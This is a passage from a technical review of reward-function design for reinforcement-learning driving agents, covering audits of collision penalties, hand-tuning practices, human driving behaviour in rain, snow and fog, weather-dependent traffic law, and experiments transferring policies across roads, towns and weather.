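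The other reward that passed, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, requires 1.02 km per collision. It is the strictest of the nine, yet Knox and colleagues estimate that a driver could meet that requirement while crashing 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. That implies a benchmark of roughly 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenager. The benchmark is rough because it multiplies the estimated crash rate of all US drivers of that age by 37 and counts only collisions reported to the police, whereas a simulator counts every scrape. The first version of their paper gave the ratio as 4,666. These uncertainties are far too small to account for a difference of three orders of magnitude.

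The results also depend on settings that nobody chose to express a view about risk, such as the time limit. Isele and colleagues allow 60 seconds instead of 20 at junctions where the view is blocked. Waiting out the limit then scores −3, and if nothing else changes, the acceptable distance per collision falls from 110 metres to 47. The longer time limit alone therefore makes a higher crash rate acceptable under this reward at the junctions where the driver can see least.

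For rewards that pay for progress and give a parked car nothing, the calculation becomes very simple. Let k be the reward for driving one kilometre, C the collision penalty and L the length of the route. Arriving scores kL and crashing halfway scores kL/2 − C. Provided C is larger than kL/2, the route length cancels out and

distance per collision = C / k

The example reward from the first section gives 1 per second at its target speed and subtracts 10 for a crash. At 50 km/h, ten seconds of driving, or 139 metres, is therefore enough to offset a crash. The reward also fails the parking test, because a crash halfway along the 500-metre street still scores 18 − 10 = 8. Raising the break-even distance even to the drunk teenager's 2,000 km per collision would take a penalty of about 144,000, which is the same order of magnitude as the penalties that would make the agent slow down on wet and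 snowy roads.

Changing only the target speed changes the acceptable crash rate per kilometre. At 120 km/h, ten seconds of driving covers 333 metres, so the same penalty of 10 requires more than twice the distance per collision on a highway as in town. A designer who sets the target speed to the posted limit also changes this rate, probably without meaning to.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all described much the same process. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until the driving looked acceptable.

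This process fits a reward to its test setting because the designer corrects only the faults that appear there. Suppose a designer tunes the example reward in a dry simulated town. With a collision penalty of 2, the agent clips parked cars. Raising the penalty to 10 stops this, and the designer moves on. A penalty of 100,000 might have produced the same driving in that town, so the designer can't tell from this test which of the two is better. The difference matters a great deal on a wet road, which the designer never tested.

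Tuning also fits the reward to the learning algorithm and the length of training used in the process. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, which gives it more time to find behaviour the designer never observed. If a paper then compares several algorithms, the one used for tuning has an unfair advantage.

They accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune a shaping reward that is kept separate from the true one, and may correct the true reward after the agent's behaviour reveals something the designer had missed about the goal, such as an outcome left out of the formula.

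The evidence that designers tune rewards this way is good for the eight groups, and Knox and colleagues suspected from informal conversations that the practice is widespread in other fields. The harm is less well established, because they knew of no research on the consequences of such tuning and could only argue, without measurements, that tuned rewards fail elsewhere.

Incomplete reporting makes the problem harder for others to spot. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a drive. Without the step length, a reader can't tell how long an agent must drive well to offset a collision penalty.

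### Rewards that ignore context

Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed a partly overlapping set of papers that runs to 2023. They cite five papers as examples of fixing the target speed, typically at the speed limit. Most rewards serve a single use case, most commonly city driving, followed by merging, lane changes and racing. The review found no paper that modified its reward for the driving context, and no mechanism for switching between rewards as a car goes from one use case to another.

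The audited reward functions include little traffic law. Most cover only basics such as staying in the lane and keeping to the speed limit, and none can relax one rule when it conflicts with another. Anyone adapting them to another country would have to add most of that country's traffic law.

The finding that no reward was context-aware needs some qualification, because the same review describes five papers whose rewards switch between values depending on features of the current state. Abouelazm and colleagues object that such conditions multiply quickly in realistic traffic and take a lot of expert knowledge to write. Their sample also includes the reward from Liang and colleagues (2018), which penalises different steering angles depending on whether the car is told to turn left, turn right or go straight.

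Outside the review's sample, Toromanoff and colleagues (2020) set the target speed according to traffic lights and obstacles, and penalise heading errors less when the car is turning at a junction. Rewards that depended on the situation therefore already existed, but they responded to momentary conditions or the current manoeuvre. The review found none that responded to a lasting condition such as region or weather. The difference in code is small, since either kind is a branch in the formula, but few of these researchers would have had a reason to add a branch for a lasting condition while training for a single use case.

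An audit can show what designers wrote and, by arithmetic, which drives their formulas score higher, but not whether a context-aware reward would have produced better driving. Testing that requires training agents under both kinds of reward and comparing them on the same roads. The worst faults the audit found have nothing to do with context. A reward that scores a crash above staying parked is wrong in every country and in all weather, so writing a separate version for snow would not fix it. Such a reward is also a poor baseline, because if a context-aware reward beats it in a trial, the reason may be a bad constant in the fixed reward.

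### Urban and highway constants

The table below compares terms from urban and highway rewards. Besides the papers already mentioned, it includes the 2024 *Efficient and Generalized* paper, whose 8 m/s threshold appeared in the first section, and two highway papers from the audit, by Min, Kim and Huh (2019) and Aradi and colleagues (2018). Speed v is in m/s unless another unit is given.

| Paper | Road | Speed or progress | Collision | Lane and rule terms |
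|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | Urban | +1 per metre, +0.05 per km/h gained | −0.00002 for total damage | −2 for moving fully onto the sidewalk or into the other lane |
| Liang and colleagues | Urban | Speed in km/h, limited to discourage speeding | −100 for a vehicle or pedestrian, −50 for other objects | −100 for touching the sidewalk or opposite lane |
| Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka | Urban roundabout | The smaller of v and 10 − v | −10 | −1 for leaving the lane |
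| *Efficient and Generalized* | Urban | v, less 10 above 8 m/s | −200 | −1 for leaving the lane |
| Wang and colleagues | Urban | Penalty for missing the desired speed, +100 on arrival | −50 | −10 for a red light, −1 for the wrong lane |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | Urban | 1 − (gap to target speed in km/h) / 40 | −1 | Up to −0.5 for distance from the planned path |
| Min, Kim and Huh | Highway | (speed in km/h − 40) / 40, between 40 and 80 km/h | −10 | +0.5 for overtaking, −0.25 for a lane change |
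| Aradi and colleagues | Highway | – | – | Favours the right-hand lane when it is free |

Some of these constants clearly suit only one kind of road. The reward of Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka is highest at 5 m/s (18 km/h). At a highway speed of 100 km/h, it would give −17.8 every tenth of a second, a larger penalty than for a collision. An agent trained on a highway with this reward would learn to drive very slowly.

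The *Efficient and Generalized* formula errs in the opposite direction. Its penalty for exceeding 8 m/s is a flat 10, while the reward for speed keeps rising, so beyond 18 m/s (65 km/h) the agent earns more per step than at the intended limit. In a simulated town, tight streets and traffic may keep the agent from discovering this, but on an open highway nothing in the speed terms would deter it from driving that fast. The highway reward of Min, Kim and Huh is likewise a poor fit for town streets, because the lowest speed it allows is 40 km/h.

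All three problems concern speed, and adding the posted speed limit to the formula would remove much of each. The right-hand-lane term depends on local law. None of the listed constants relates to weather.

Collision penalties vary so much between papers on the same kind of road that they don't show what different roads require. One measure of a penalty is how far a car has to drive to earn it back. At the speeds and step lengths that Knox and colleagues assume, that distance is 0.8 metres for Toromanoff and colleagues, 1 metre for Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, about 3 metres for Liang and colleagues, and about 7 metres for the highway reward of Min, Kim and Huh. Nobody thinks a crash is only as bad as losing a few metres of progress. The penalties reflect what made training work in each simulator, and they are almost no guide to how people in cities or on highways weigh safety against time.

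### Newer papers

Of the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed, 13 simply add up their reward terms and nine use hand-tuned weights. A plain sum also has hand-set weights, since a collision term of −10 counts twice as much as a speed term at its peak of 5. A few other papers infer the reward or its weights from recorded driving. Another ranks its objectives in strict order, which removes the need for weights but still requires a person to set a threshold for each objective.

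The 2025 review by Delavari and colleagues suggests that rewards are still written for particular tasks. Besides the usual terms for collisions, speed and lane position, it lists rewards for timing a merge to reach a gap in traffic, keeping a safe time gap to the car ahead, and carrying out a turn command. Some of the agents it covers receive the road's speed limit as an input, which lets the policy respond to road type even if the reward stays the same.

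Some reward functions still used fixed constants in 2025, such as Li and Okhrin's collision penalties. Villin and colleagues' 2026 method instead infers weights from demonstrations, though a person still has to choose the features. Other researchers have trained networks to predict the weights, or policies that take the weights as an input. It is harder to say how many current projects still set their weights by hand, because the eight groups who described their tuning to Knox and colleagues had all published by 2020, and a list of the terms in newer papers doesn't show how anyone chose the numbers.

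## What human drivers, traffic law and deployed vehicles show

Published reward functions are a poor guide to what people want from a drive, and recordings of human drivers provide more direct evidence. The recordings show that people change their speed and following distance with the weather and the road, but they do not show whether people's objectives change too.

### Slowing down in rain, snow and fog

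Ahmed and Ghasemzadeh (2018), in *The impacts of heavy rain on speed and headway Behaviors*, found that the probability of driving more than 5 km/h below the speed limit was 23% higher in light rain and 29% higher in heavy rain than in clear weather. They used SHRP2, a large American study that recorded ordinary trips with cameras and sensors in participants' cars, and compared trips in rain with clear-weather trips by the same driver, in the same vehicle, on the same route. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a driving simulator, reports the result more broadly, as a 23 to 29% increase in the probability of slowing down in rain.

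This measure shows how often drivers' speeds fall below a threshold, but little about how much they slow down. Where the limit is 100 km/h, it counts a driver who slows from 96 to 94 km/h but not one who slows from 110 to 100.

Ahmed, Ghasemzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Performance and Behavior in Adverse Weather Conditions*, extended the work to snow and fog. They took 212 freeway trips in bad weather and 424 matching trips in clear weather, by 145 drivers, most of them under 30. Their counts give the following shares of driving below the speed limit:

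| Weather | Below the limit in that weather | Below the limit on matching clear trips | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 47% | 25% | 2.7 |
| Fog | 32% | 18% | 2.1 |
| Snow | 64% | 20% | 6.9 |

Slow driving was about three times as common in snow. The odds ratio of 6.9 is higher because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

Ahmed and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to 10,606 minutes of driving to separate the effect of weather from those of visibility, traffic and the driver's characteristics. In this model, the odds of driving more slowly relative to the limit were 9.29 times as high in snow as in clear weather, 1.55 times as high in rain and 1.29 times as high in fog. The rain figure is lower than in the table partly because the model includes poor visibility as a separate factor, which multiplies the odds by 1.75. Rain with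 poor visibility therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Differences between people were as large as the effect of rain. The odds of slowing were about half as high for drivers who had covered more than 20,000 miles in the previous year as for those who drove least, and 3.3 times as high for widowed drivers as for single ones. Many of the 10,606 minutes come from the same drivers, so these estimates are less precise than that number might suggest. They still suggest that a designer who adjusts a reward for rain but gives every passenger the same weights may be ignoring the larger source of variation.

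On average, drivers slow down only slightly in rain. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, cites a Swedish study in which drivers slowed by about 2.5% (2 km/h) on roads with an 80 km/h limit and about 5% (5.5 km/h) on roads with a 110 km/h limit. They slowed more in snow. To still be able to stop within 60 metres in rain, drivers would have to slow by about 24%, based on the friction values used earlier.

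### Following distance

Ahmed and colleagues measured the time gap, the time a car needs to cover the distance to the vehicle in front. They compared 111 sets of trips, each with at least one bad-weather trip and one clear-weather trip by the same driver. The average gap was longer than in clear weather by 0.11 seconds in very light rain, 0.13 in light rain and 0.24 in moderate rain. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a car travels 6 metres in 0.24 seconds.

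In snow the gap grew by 1.64 seconds, but this figure comes from only four sets of trips and is hard to interpret because the analysis excluded distances above 60 metres. The snow trips averaged 27 m/s. At that speed, the longest gap the analysis could include was 2.2 seconds, which leaves little room for an increase of 1.64 seconds. Much of the increase may come from slow traffic, where the same distance takes longer to cover. The cut-off also removes any driver who dropped back more than 60 metres, so the analysis could miss the most cautious behaviour.

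DrivingTests.co.nz, a website for learner drivers in New Zealand, recommends doubling the gap to four seconds in the wet, whereas the American drivers added at most a quarter of a second on average in rain. A designer who infers the target gap from recordings would therefore write quite a different reward for the same wet road from one who takes it from safety advice.

SWOV reports that some studies found drivers leaving longer gaps in fog and others found shorter ones, possibly because some drivers stay close to the car ahead to use it as a reference point. Two drivers who both want to avoid a crash could therefore respond to the same fog in opposite ways.

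### Differences between regions

The SHRP2 recordings come from six American states, so regions can be compared using the same instruments and method. In free-flowing traffic, drivers in Indiana slowed by about 33% in rain and drivers in Washington by about 3%. In snow, the reduction was 18% in New York and 9% in Pennsylvania. In fog, it was 6% in Florida and 2% in Washington.

The elevenfold difference in rain is weak evidence. Indiana supplied only 1% of the rain data, while Washington supplied 44%, so a few trips in a heavy storm could account for the Indiana figure. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that sample sizes affect these differences, but still conclude that models of driving in bad weather need to be calibrated to local drivers and their familiarity with the conditions.

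Drivers may behave differently because some are more familiar with the conditions, even if they share the same values. A driver who meets heavy rain every week may have learned how much grip the tyres keep, and may drive faster than a newcomer who is equally keen to avoid a crash. This kind of difference is not a reason to change an agent's reward.

Comparisons between countries have the same difficulty and others. The Swedish and American slowdowns aren't directly comparable because the studies differed in roads, measures and rain intensity. A useful comparison would hold those fixed, along with the speed limit and traffic volume. Any remaining difference might still come from police enforcement, tyres or driver training rather than from how people value safety, time and comfort.

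### City streets and motorways

Road type affects how people follow other vehicles, although the pattern is more complex than town versus motorway. Hjelkrem (2016), in *Heavy Vehicle Following Behavior*, analysed about 21 million vehicle passages at detectors on Norwegian roads with different numbers of lanes, speed limits and surroundings. He estimated that the vehicle ahead starts to determine a driver's speed when the time gap falls below an average of 3.9 seconds for cars and 5.8 seconds for trucks.

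For cars, the number of lanes mattered most. The threshold was about 0.75 seconds longer on two-lane roads than on wider ones, perhaps because drivers who can't easily overtake have to adapt to a slower vehicle sooner. For trucks, it was about one second longer in urban areas than in rural ones. The speed limit had no apparent effect on the threshold.

Hjelkrem also estimated the gap that drivers try to keep once they are following. For cars it was 1.1 seconds, which is 15 metres at 50 km/h and 31 metres at 100 km/h. A reward term with a target distance of 15 metres would suit a town street but encourage tailgating on a motorway, whereas a target in seconds would need much less adjustment. A target in seconds doesn't remove all the variation, because he found that trucks had a preferred gap of 2.0 seconds in rural areas and 2.8 seconds where the limit was 60 km/h.

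Siebert and Wallis (2019) found that the time gap to the vehicle ahead that people considered comfortable got shorter as speed increased and generally longer in poor visibility. They infer that highly automated vehicles will need to adapt their gaps to speed and visibility.

Ahmed and Ghasemzadeh found that drivers were less likely to exceed the speed limit on road segments where it was higher. A reward that uses the posted limit as its target speed would therefore match human driving better on roads with higher limits. However, a designer may want the agent to obey limits even where people ignore them.

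### The same slowdown, different goals

A simple model shows why inverse reinforcement learning can't recover a driver's goals from recordings like these alone. Suppose a driver chooses the speed v that minimises the cost per kilometre

cost = a/v + b × v²/μ

where a is how much the driver values time, b is how strongly the driver wants to avoid a crash, and μ is the friction of the road. The model assumes that crash risk rises with the square of speed and falls with friction. The best speed is then

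v = (a × μ / 2b)^(1/3)

If rain halves the friction and the driver's values stay the same, the best speed falls by 21%. Suppose an observer sees a fall of only 3%. The driver may believe that friction fell by only 9%. Or the driver may know that friction halved but be in more of a hurry, with a ratio a/b 83% higher than on the dry road. Both explanations predict the same speed, because the speed depends only on the product of μ and a/b.

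Matched trips don't remove this ambiguity, because they hold the driver and the route constant but not the reason for the journey. SWOV notes that people postpone or cancel trips in bad weather, or take another route. Someone who goes out in snow only for urgent appointments will appear to value time more highly in snow, even if they would hurry just as much for the same appointments in good weather.

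Crash statistics are limited evidence of whether drivers' objectives change in bad weather. SWOV cites a review of European studies from 1991 to 2016, all of which reported higher crash rates in rain than in similar conditions without rain. A later Finnish study found a relatively small increase. SWOV takes the higher crash risk in bad weather as a sign that drivers don't adjust enough. In the model, however, a driver who knows the true friction and keeps the same values still accepts about 26% more crash risk per kilometre when friction halves, because restoring the old level of safety would take too much time. A higher crash rate is therefore compatible with an unchanged objective and an accurate view of the road. If the driver slows by only 3%, the risk in the model rises by 88%, so the size of the increase could help researchers tell whether drivers adjust too little, if they knew the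 true relation between speed, friction and crashes.

Hjelkrem and his co-author Ryeng resolve the ambiguity by assumption. They combined speed, vehicle weight and time gap into what they call the Chosen Risk Index:

index = speed × weight / time gap

A driver who slows from 80 to 70 km/h and lengthens the gap from 2 to 2.5 seconds lowers the index by 30%. The index was calculated for 67,723 vehicles at a Norwegian roadside detector, with a dry road in clear daylight as the reference condition. For cars, the modelled index is 21.4 in the reference condition, 20.5 in light rain on a wet road and 7.4 on a snow-covered road in clear daylight. The last condition had only 18 observations, cars and trucks combined. For trucks, rain and snowfall had no significant effect, but snow on the road more than halved the index.

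Hjelkrem and Ryeng assume that drivers always aim for the level of risk they choose in normal conditions. On that assumption, a lower index on snow means that drivers perceive more danger. If drivers instead always judge the danger correctly, some of the same change could reflect a lower tolerance for risk. The detector's measurements of speed, weight and gap cannot distinguish between these explanations.

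The fixed-target assumption also gives the driver a different goal from the cost model above. A driver with a target level of risk slows until the risk returns to that level, whatever the delay, while a driver who trades time against risk slows less. Either goal can stay the same in all weather and still produce a different speed in rain.

Ahmed and colleagues had a related problem when they fitted Gipps's standard car-following model to their recordings. The model predicts a driver's speed from quantities such as reaction time, preferred braking and the braking expected of the car ahead. The fitted reaction time averaged 0.8 seconds in clear weather and 1.2 seconds in snow, but this may not mean that snow slows people's reactions. Several of the quantities were strongly correlated, so a longer reaction time could have a similar effect in the model to an expectation of harder braking ahead.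 Ahmed and colleagues therefore compared the driving that the fitted models produced and put little weight on the individual values.

Researchers can narrow the possibilities by measuring preferences more directly. Siebert, Oehl and colleagues used a driving simulator to find, to within a tenth of a second, the time gap at which people began to feel at risk or uncomfortable. They gradually increased or decreased the gap in city, rural and highway settings, at 50, 100 and 150 km/h. Repeating the experiment with weather that looked different but left the braking distance unchanged, and telling participants that it was unchanged, would come closer to isolating a change in what people want.

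Researchers know an artificial agent's reward because they wrote it. In the simulator built by Zhu and colleagues, rain changes the road's friction, and the policy receives the water depth and surface type as inputs. They report that policies with this information drove more safely on a wet road and still reached their destinations as often. The average peak deceleration needed to avoid a crash, their measure of safety, fell from 58.7 to 27.8 m/s². An agent can therefore adapt to rain through what it observes, without a separate reward for rain. However, the result does not show that the agent drove safely. The simulated road had a friction of about 0.001, far slipperier than the snowy road in the earlier example, and 27.8 m/s² exceeds the roughly 8 m/s² that tyres can deliver even on a dry road.

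### Traffic rules that depend on conditions

Traffic law already depends on context in ways that the published rewards do not. The French highway code lowers the usual motorway limit from 130 to 110 km/h in rain. German road traffic regulations limit speed to 50 km/h when fog, snow or rain reduces visibility below 50 metres.

As with ordinary speed limits, the limit in force can be an input to a single formula. A map of speed limits alone would give the wrong limit on a wet French motorway, so the agent also needs to know that it is raining, or how far it can see, and the designer has to decide what counts as rain.

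German law goes further and requires drivers to adapt their speed to the road, traffic, visibility and weather, and generally to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. This is close to the condition in the 60-metre example, so German legislators have chosen one rule for all weather. The rule is harder to enforce and to code than a posted speed limit, because someone has to estimate the friction.

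According to Ahmed and colleagues, many American roads have variable speed limits linked to the weather, and Wyoming uses them on its interstate highways. If an agent reads these limits from signs or receives them electronically, the road authority does much of the work of adapting to weather that the reward designer would otherwise have to do.

Posted speed limits reflect driver behavior as well as physics. Ahmed and colleagues studied drivers partly to help Wyoming set limits that people will obey. A limit chosen for compliance partly follows existing habits, including any tendency to slow too little in rain. A reward that peaks at this limit would pass those habits on to the agent. Treating the limit as an upper bound and adding a separate, sufficiently large penalty for crashes would avoid this.

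Speed limits also have to suit drivers with very different abilities. FHWA, the US federal highway agency, cites brake reaction times from as low as 0.64 seconds for drivers alert to a signal to over 3.5 seconds for those who aren't. At 80 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in the shorter time and 78 metres in the longer one. An automated vehicle that consistently reacts within half a second could stop in a shorter distance than most people from the same speed. Its best speed in rain may therefore differ from a careful human's, even if their goals are the same.

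### Adapting vehicles on the road

The problem already arises in a limited form in driver assistance systems on the market. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed chosen by the driver and slows the car to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, so the driver still makes much of the adjustment for rain. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a connected road system could warn drivers to turn cruise control off in bad weather, which would leave the whole adjustment to the driver.

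A driverless taxi has no driver to make that adjustment, so its operator has to build it in. Moving a service to a new city or climate can require changes to perception, maps, traffic rules or driving style, and different changes can produce the same visible behaviour.

In snow or heavy rain, perception is the most likely reason for a change. Ahmed and colleagues note that camera-based assistance systems may have trouble detecting objects in bad weather, while those using radar or laser sensors are less susceptible. If a vehicle can see only 40 metres ahead instead of 60, its highest safe speed on a dry road falls from 86 to 66 km/h, assuming a one-second delay before braking. The loss of friction in rain alone causes almost the same reduction. An operator who improved the sensors could let the car drive faster in bad weather without changing the reward.

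Maps supply lane positions, speed limits and junction layouts. A new map changes the agent's inputs, but in most designs the reward can stay the same. Traffic rules need more care because some reward terms may depend on them. If a company moves its cars from the United States to Japan, they must drive on the left, so any reward term that favours the right-hand lane must change or refer to "the side required by law". A term for staying near the centre of the assigned lane can stay the same.

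Driving style is the part of adapting to a new city most closely tied to reward weights. An operator might accept smaller gaps when merging in a city where drivers rarely leave larger ones. A fixed objective could also produce this behavior, because a car that waits for a large gap in dense traffic may never merge. A change in weights would mean that the operator accepts more risk or passenger discomfort for each minute saved than it did in the previous city.

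When an operator says its vehicle has learned to drive in snow, on freeways or on the left, readers can't tell whether the vehicle's objective changed. To show whether it did, the operator would have to disclose the reward or cost function used in each setting, or test the old and new weights with the same sensors, maps and rules.

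## Transfer experiments across road types, towns and weather

In a simulator, researchers can keep a car's sensors and the traffic rules fixed, move a trained policy to a new road and count the crashes. If the policy gets no further training there, they call the test zero-shot transfer. Most of these experiments move only the policy, so a poor result doesn't establish that the new road needs a different reward. The policy may have failed because of what the agent can perceive, the shape of the road or situations it never met in training.

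### From intersections and roundabouts to highways

Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*, trained agents at an intersection without traffic lights and tested them on a highway merge. They compared three systems in Highway-Env, a simple open-source traffic simulator:

- an end-to-end policy, which sets steering and acceleration directly
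- a conventional controller, which plans the car's motion 16 steps ahead ten times a second and carries out the first step of the cheapest plan
- a hybrid, in which a learned policy picks a target speed and the controller does the driving

Both learned policies trained under the same reward. It gives 20 for arriving, −50 for a collision and −10 for leaving the road. Every other step earns 2.0 at the maximum allowed speed in the middle of a clear lane, and less for driving slowly, abruptly or close to other vehicles. Each system then drove 1,000 times at each traffic level, with these success rates:

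| Test | Vehicles at the start | Hybrid | Controller alone | End-to-end policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 2 | 94.8% | 89.4% | 83.4% |
| Intersection | 5 | 82.6% | 77.6% | 73.8% |
| Intersection | 10 | 67.3% | 62.8% | 53.3% |
| Highway merge | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Highway merge | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Highway merge | 4 | 83.3% | 87.8% | 0% |

The end-to-end policy drove off the road within the first few steps in all 3,000 merging trials. Leaving the road subtracts 10 from the reward and ends the drive, while completing the merge adds 20 on top of the reward for each step. The intersection reward the policy was trained on therefore ranks these outcomes correctly on the merge too, so it doesn't explain the failure.

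A more likely cause is that the policy could not observe the shape of the road. The inputs Rahmani and colleagues describe are the position, speed and heading of up to ten vehicles, plus six summary figures such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. None of these shows where the edges of the road are. If the end-to-end policy used the same inputs, it had to memorise the shape of one intersection, and its steering would not have worked on a road with a different shape. The controller instead follows a reference path for whichever road it is on. It was also not trained, so its success shows only that hand-written rules can work on both roads.

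In the densest merging traffic, the controller did better alone than with the learned target speeds, the reverse of the result at the intersection. Rahmani and colleagues think the policy had learned to adjust its speed for traffic from several directions, which disturbed the merge. The reward may also have contributed. The penalty for a collision is only as large as the reward for 2.5 seconds of fast driving in a clear lane, which might encourage an agent to try narrow gaps. Training a second policy on the merge under the same reward would help to separate the two explanations. If that policy beat the controller, the problem would be the transferred policy rather than the reward.

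In an older experiment in the same simulator, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Safe, Efficient, Comfort, and Energy-saving Automated Driving through Roundabout*, moved a policy from a roundabout to highway driving and merging. Their reward is

R = 0.6 × safety + 0.25 × efficiency + 0.1 × comfort + 0.05 × energy, plus 1 on arrival

The safety term combines time to collision with closeness to the lane centre. The efficiency term is the car's speed divided by the speed limit, but it falls when the car exceeds the limit. The same formula therefore adjusts to faster roads.

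Ten experts rated the transferred policy on a scale from 1 to 3. On the highway it scored 3.0 for both lane keeping and car following, and 1.0 for lane changing. On the merge it scored 3.0 for lane keeping and 1.5 for lane changing. Yuan and colleagues measured collisions over 50 runs in the roundabout, but they report only these ratings for the new roads. The ratings show that the driving looked competent to the experts, which is weaker evidence than a collision count.

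Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor lane changes to a lack of practice, since the roundabout rarely required them. Their reward formula supports this explanation because it favours overtaking. A car stuck behind another vehicle at 20 m/s where the limit is 30 m/s loses 0.083 per step in efficiency. Ignoring comfort, moving steadily into the next lane loses about 0.06 per step while the car is away from a lane centre. The efficiency gained makes up for a three-second lane change about two seconds after it ends. An agent that maximised this reward on a highway would change lanes, so the policy is at fault for the low mark.

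### Policies that share a reward

*Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections* (Isele and Cosgun, 2017) uses the same reward function at five kinds of simulated intersection. The agent decides only when to go. It gets 1 for crossing, −1 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step.

In one experiment, a network was trained on one intersection for 25,000 iterations and copied unchanged to the others. No copied network did better than the one trained at that intersection, and on average the copies did clearly worse. Transfer worked best between similar layouts, such as from one single-lane crossing to another. Fine-tuning (further training in the new setting) usually gave better results than training from scratch, although the network forgot some of what it had learned at the original intersection. The reward stayed the same throughout, so a change in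 reward can't explain the drop after copying or the recovery after fine-tuning.

The researchers also ran a test on a real junction in California, using about a minute of recorded traffic for training. A network that had first trained in simulation needed about half as many iterations to pass 90% success on that recording. On a second recording from the same junction, success levelled off at 80%, which the researchers read as a sign of overfitting.

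A reward can support transfer and still be bad. This one's collision penalty is a tenth of that in the 2018 version that Knox and colleagues audited. If crossing takes four seconds, an agent gets a higher expected reward by going than by waiting out the 20-second limit whenever its chance of getting across is above about 5%. The fault is the same at all five intersections, so transferring policies between them can't reveal it.

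In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) varied the other drivers as well as the road. Four automated cars shared a highway with 18 simulated human drivers and had to help a vehicle merge or exit. The reward combines each car's own score with the scores of nearby vehicles, and adds a bonus when a vehicle completes its mission. The mission can be either a merge or an exit, so the same formula applies to both.

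They trained policies for 10,000 episodes in each of eight settings, formed by the two manoeuvres and four driver populations (aggressive, moderate, conservative and mixed), and tested each policy in all eight. Their measure of failure is

error = 2/3 × crash rate + 1/3 × shortfall in distance travelled

with both parts in per cent. A policy that crashes in 3% of episodes and covers 90% of the maximum distance has an error of 5.3%.

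Policies did best in the setting where they had trained. Those trained on merging could also handle exits, and vice versa. The worst results came from policies trained among conservative drivers and tested among aggressive ones. In the simulator, conservative drivers aim for a three-second gap and aggressive drivers for half a second. Valiente and colleagues think the automated cars had learned to rely on others to make room. Policies trained among moderate or mixed drivers adapted better.

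A policy moved to a city with pushier drivers could fail in the same way, even if the roads, the law and the passengers' wishes stayed the same. A reward with local weights wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent would still need practice with the local drivers. The matrix may also understate how badly the learned policies transfer, since a safety filter replaced any action that seemed likely to cause an imminent collision.

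Members of the same group had earlier changed only the policy's input. In *Towards Learning Generalizable Driving Policies from Restricted Latent Representations*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained a network to compress the traffic scene into a short code meant to be similar across roundabouts, intersections, merges and exits. They then trained driving policies for 5,000 episodes on either this code or the uncompressed scene. On a mixture of the four road types, the policies using the code had 47% fewer crashes and failed episodes.

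The two versions differed only in their inputs, so nearly half of the failures disappeared without a new reward. This was an easier test than driving on an unknown road type, because the compression network had trained on scenes from all four road types. The code also reduced crashes when training and testing used the same road type, which suggests that part of the gain came from better learning.

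### New towns and foreign traffic lights

*End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) came closest to testing a change of region. It trained an agent to drive in CARLA using a single front camera. The agent's reward, which Knox and colleagues audited, includes a target speed that depends on traffic lights and obstacles. The simulated towns have either American lights, on the far side of the junction, or European ones, which are placed elsewhere and look different to the camera.

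| Training | Intersections crossed in an unseen European-style town | Intersections crossed in an unseen American-style town |
|---|---|---|
| One American-style town | 2.4% | 42.6% |
| Two American-style towns and one European-style town | 58.4% | 36.2% |

The agent receives a penalty of 1 for running any kind of red light, and the training drive ends. Toromanoff and colleagues used the same reward design in every town, and adding a European-style town to the training raised the European result from 2.4% to 58.4%. More varied training might account for some of the gain, but the added town didn't improve the result in the American-style town. The agent trained without the European-style town probably did badly there because it couldn't recognise the European lights or hadn't learned where to look for them.

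In the same study, the best agent left the road less than once every 100 kilometres on highway stretches, so its policy seems to work. But the reward is doubtful, because the target speed never exceeds 40 km/h and the agent is therefore trained to drive on a highway at town speed. Counting how often the car leaves the road doesn't reveal this problem.

A more recent agent transferred between towns far more successfully, but its task was easier. Saleem and Kim (2026), in *CORAL*, trained it for 500,000 steps in one CARLA town and then tested it on 100 drives of 100 to 150 metres in each of eight towns. It reached its destination in 99% of drives in the training town and 68 to 98% in the other seven. On average it stayed within 0.35 metres of the planned route in every town. The reward weights shifted during training from progress towards the route and the traffic rules, but they never depended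 on the town.

The streets had no other vehicles or pedestrians. The agent also received the planned route and the state of the traffic light as numbers, so it didn't have to find the light in an image. These inputs remove the problem that made Toromanoff's single-town agent fail. Saleem and Kim found that even removing the laser scanner's readings caused no measurable loss in performance. The result shows that a policy can follow routes in unfamiliar towns under one reward, but it provides little evidence about local traffic or driving culture.

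The agent ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met across all eight towns, or 35%. The change of town wasn't the cause, because the agent ran a larger share in the training town (71 of 176, or 40%) than in the other seven (34%).

The reward may be the cause. The penalty for crossing a red light is 8, while the bonus for finishing a 125-metre route in the last stage of training is 1,300. Suppose the car is 10 seconds of driving from the end when it meets a red light that would hold it for another 10 seconds. At 20 steps per second and the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the discounted bonus is about 174 if the car drives on and about 23 if it waits. The agent also gets a reward for stopping correctly, but that reward would have to be large to make waiting the better choice. A town-specific reward wouldn't fix this, because the penalty is too small in every town.

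### Rain and snow

Weather can change the camera image, the grip of the tyres or both. Toromanoff and colleagues varied the weather during training and testing, but CARLA's weather settings change the image and not the physics, so they were testing perception. Ozturk and colleagues used a simulator in which snow barely lengthened braking distances, which makes it a weak test of whether snow needs its own reward.

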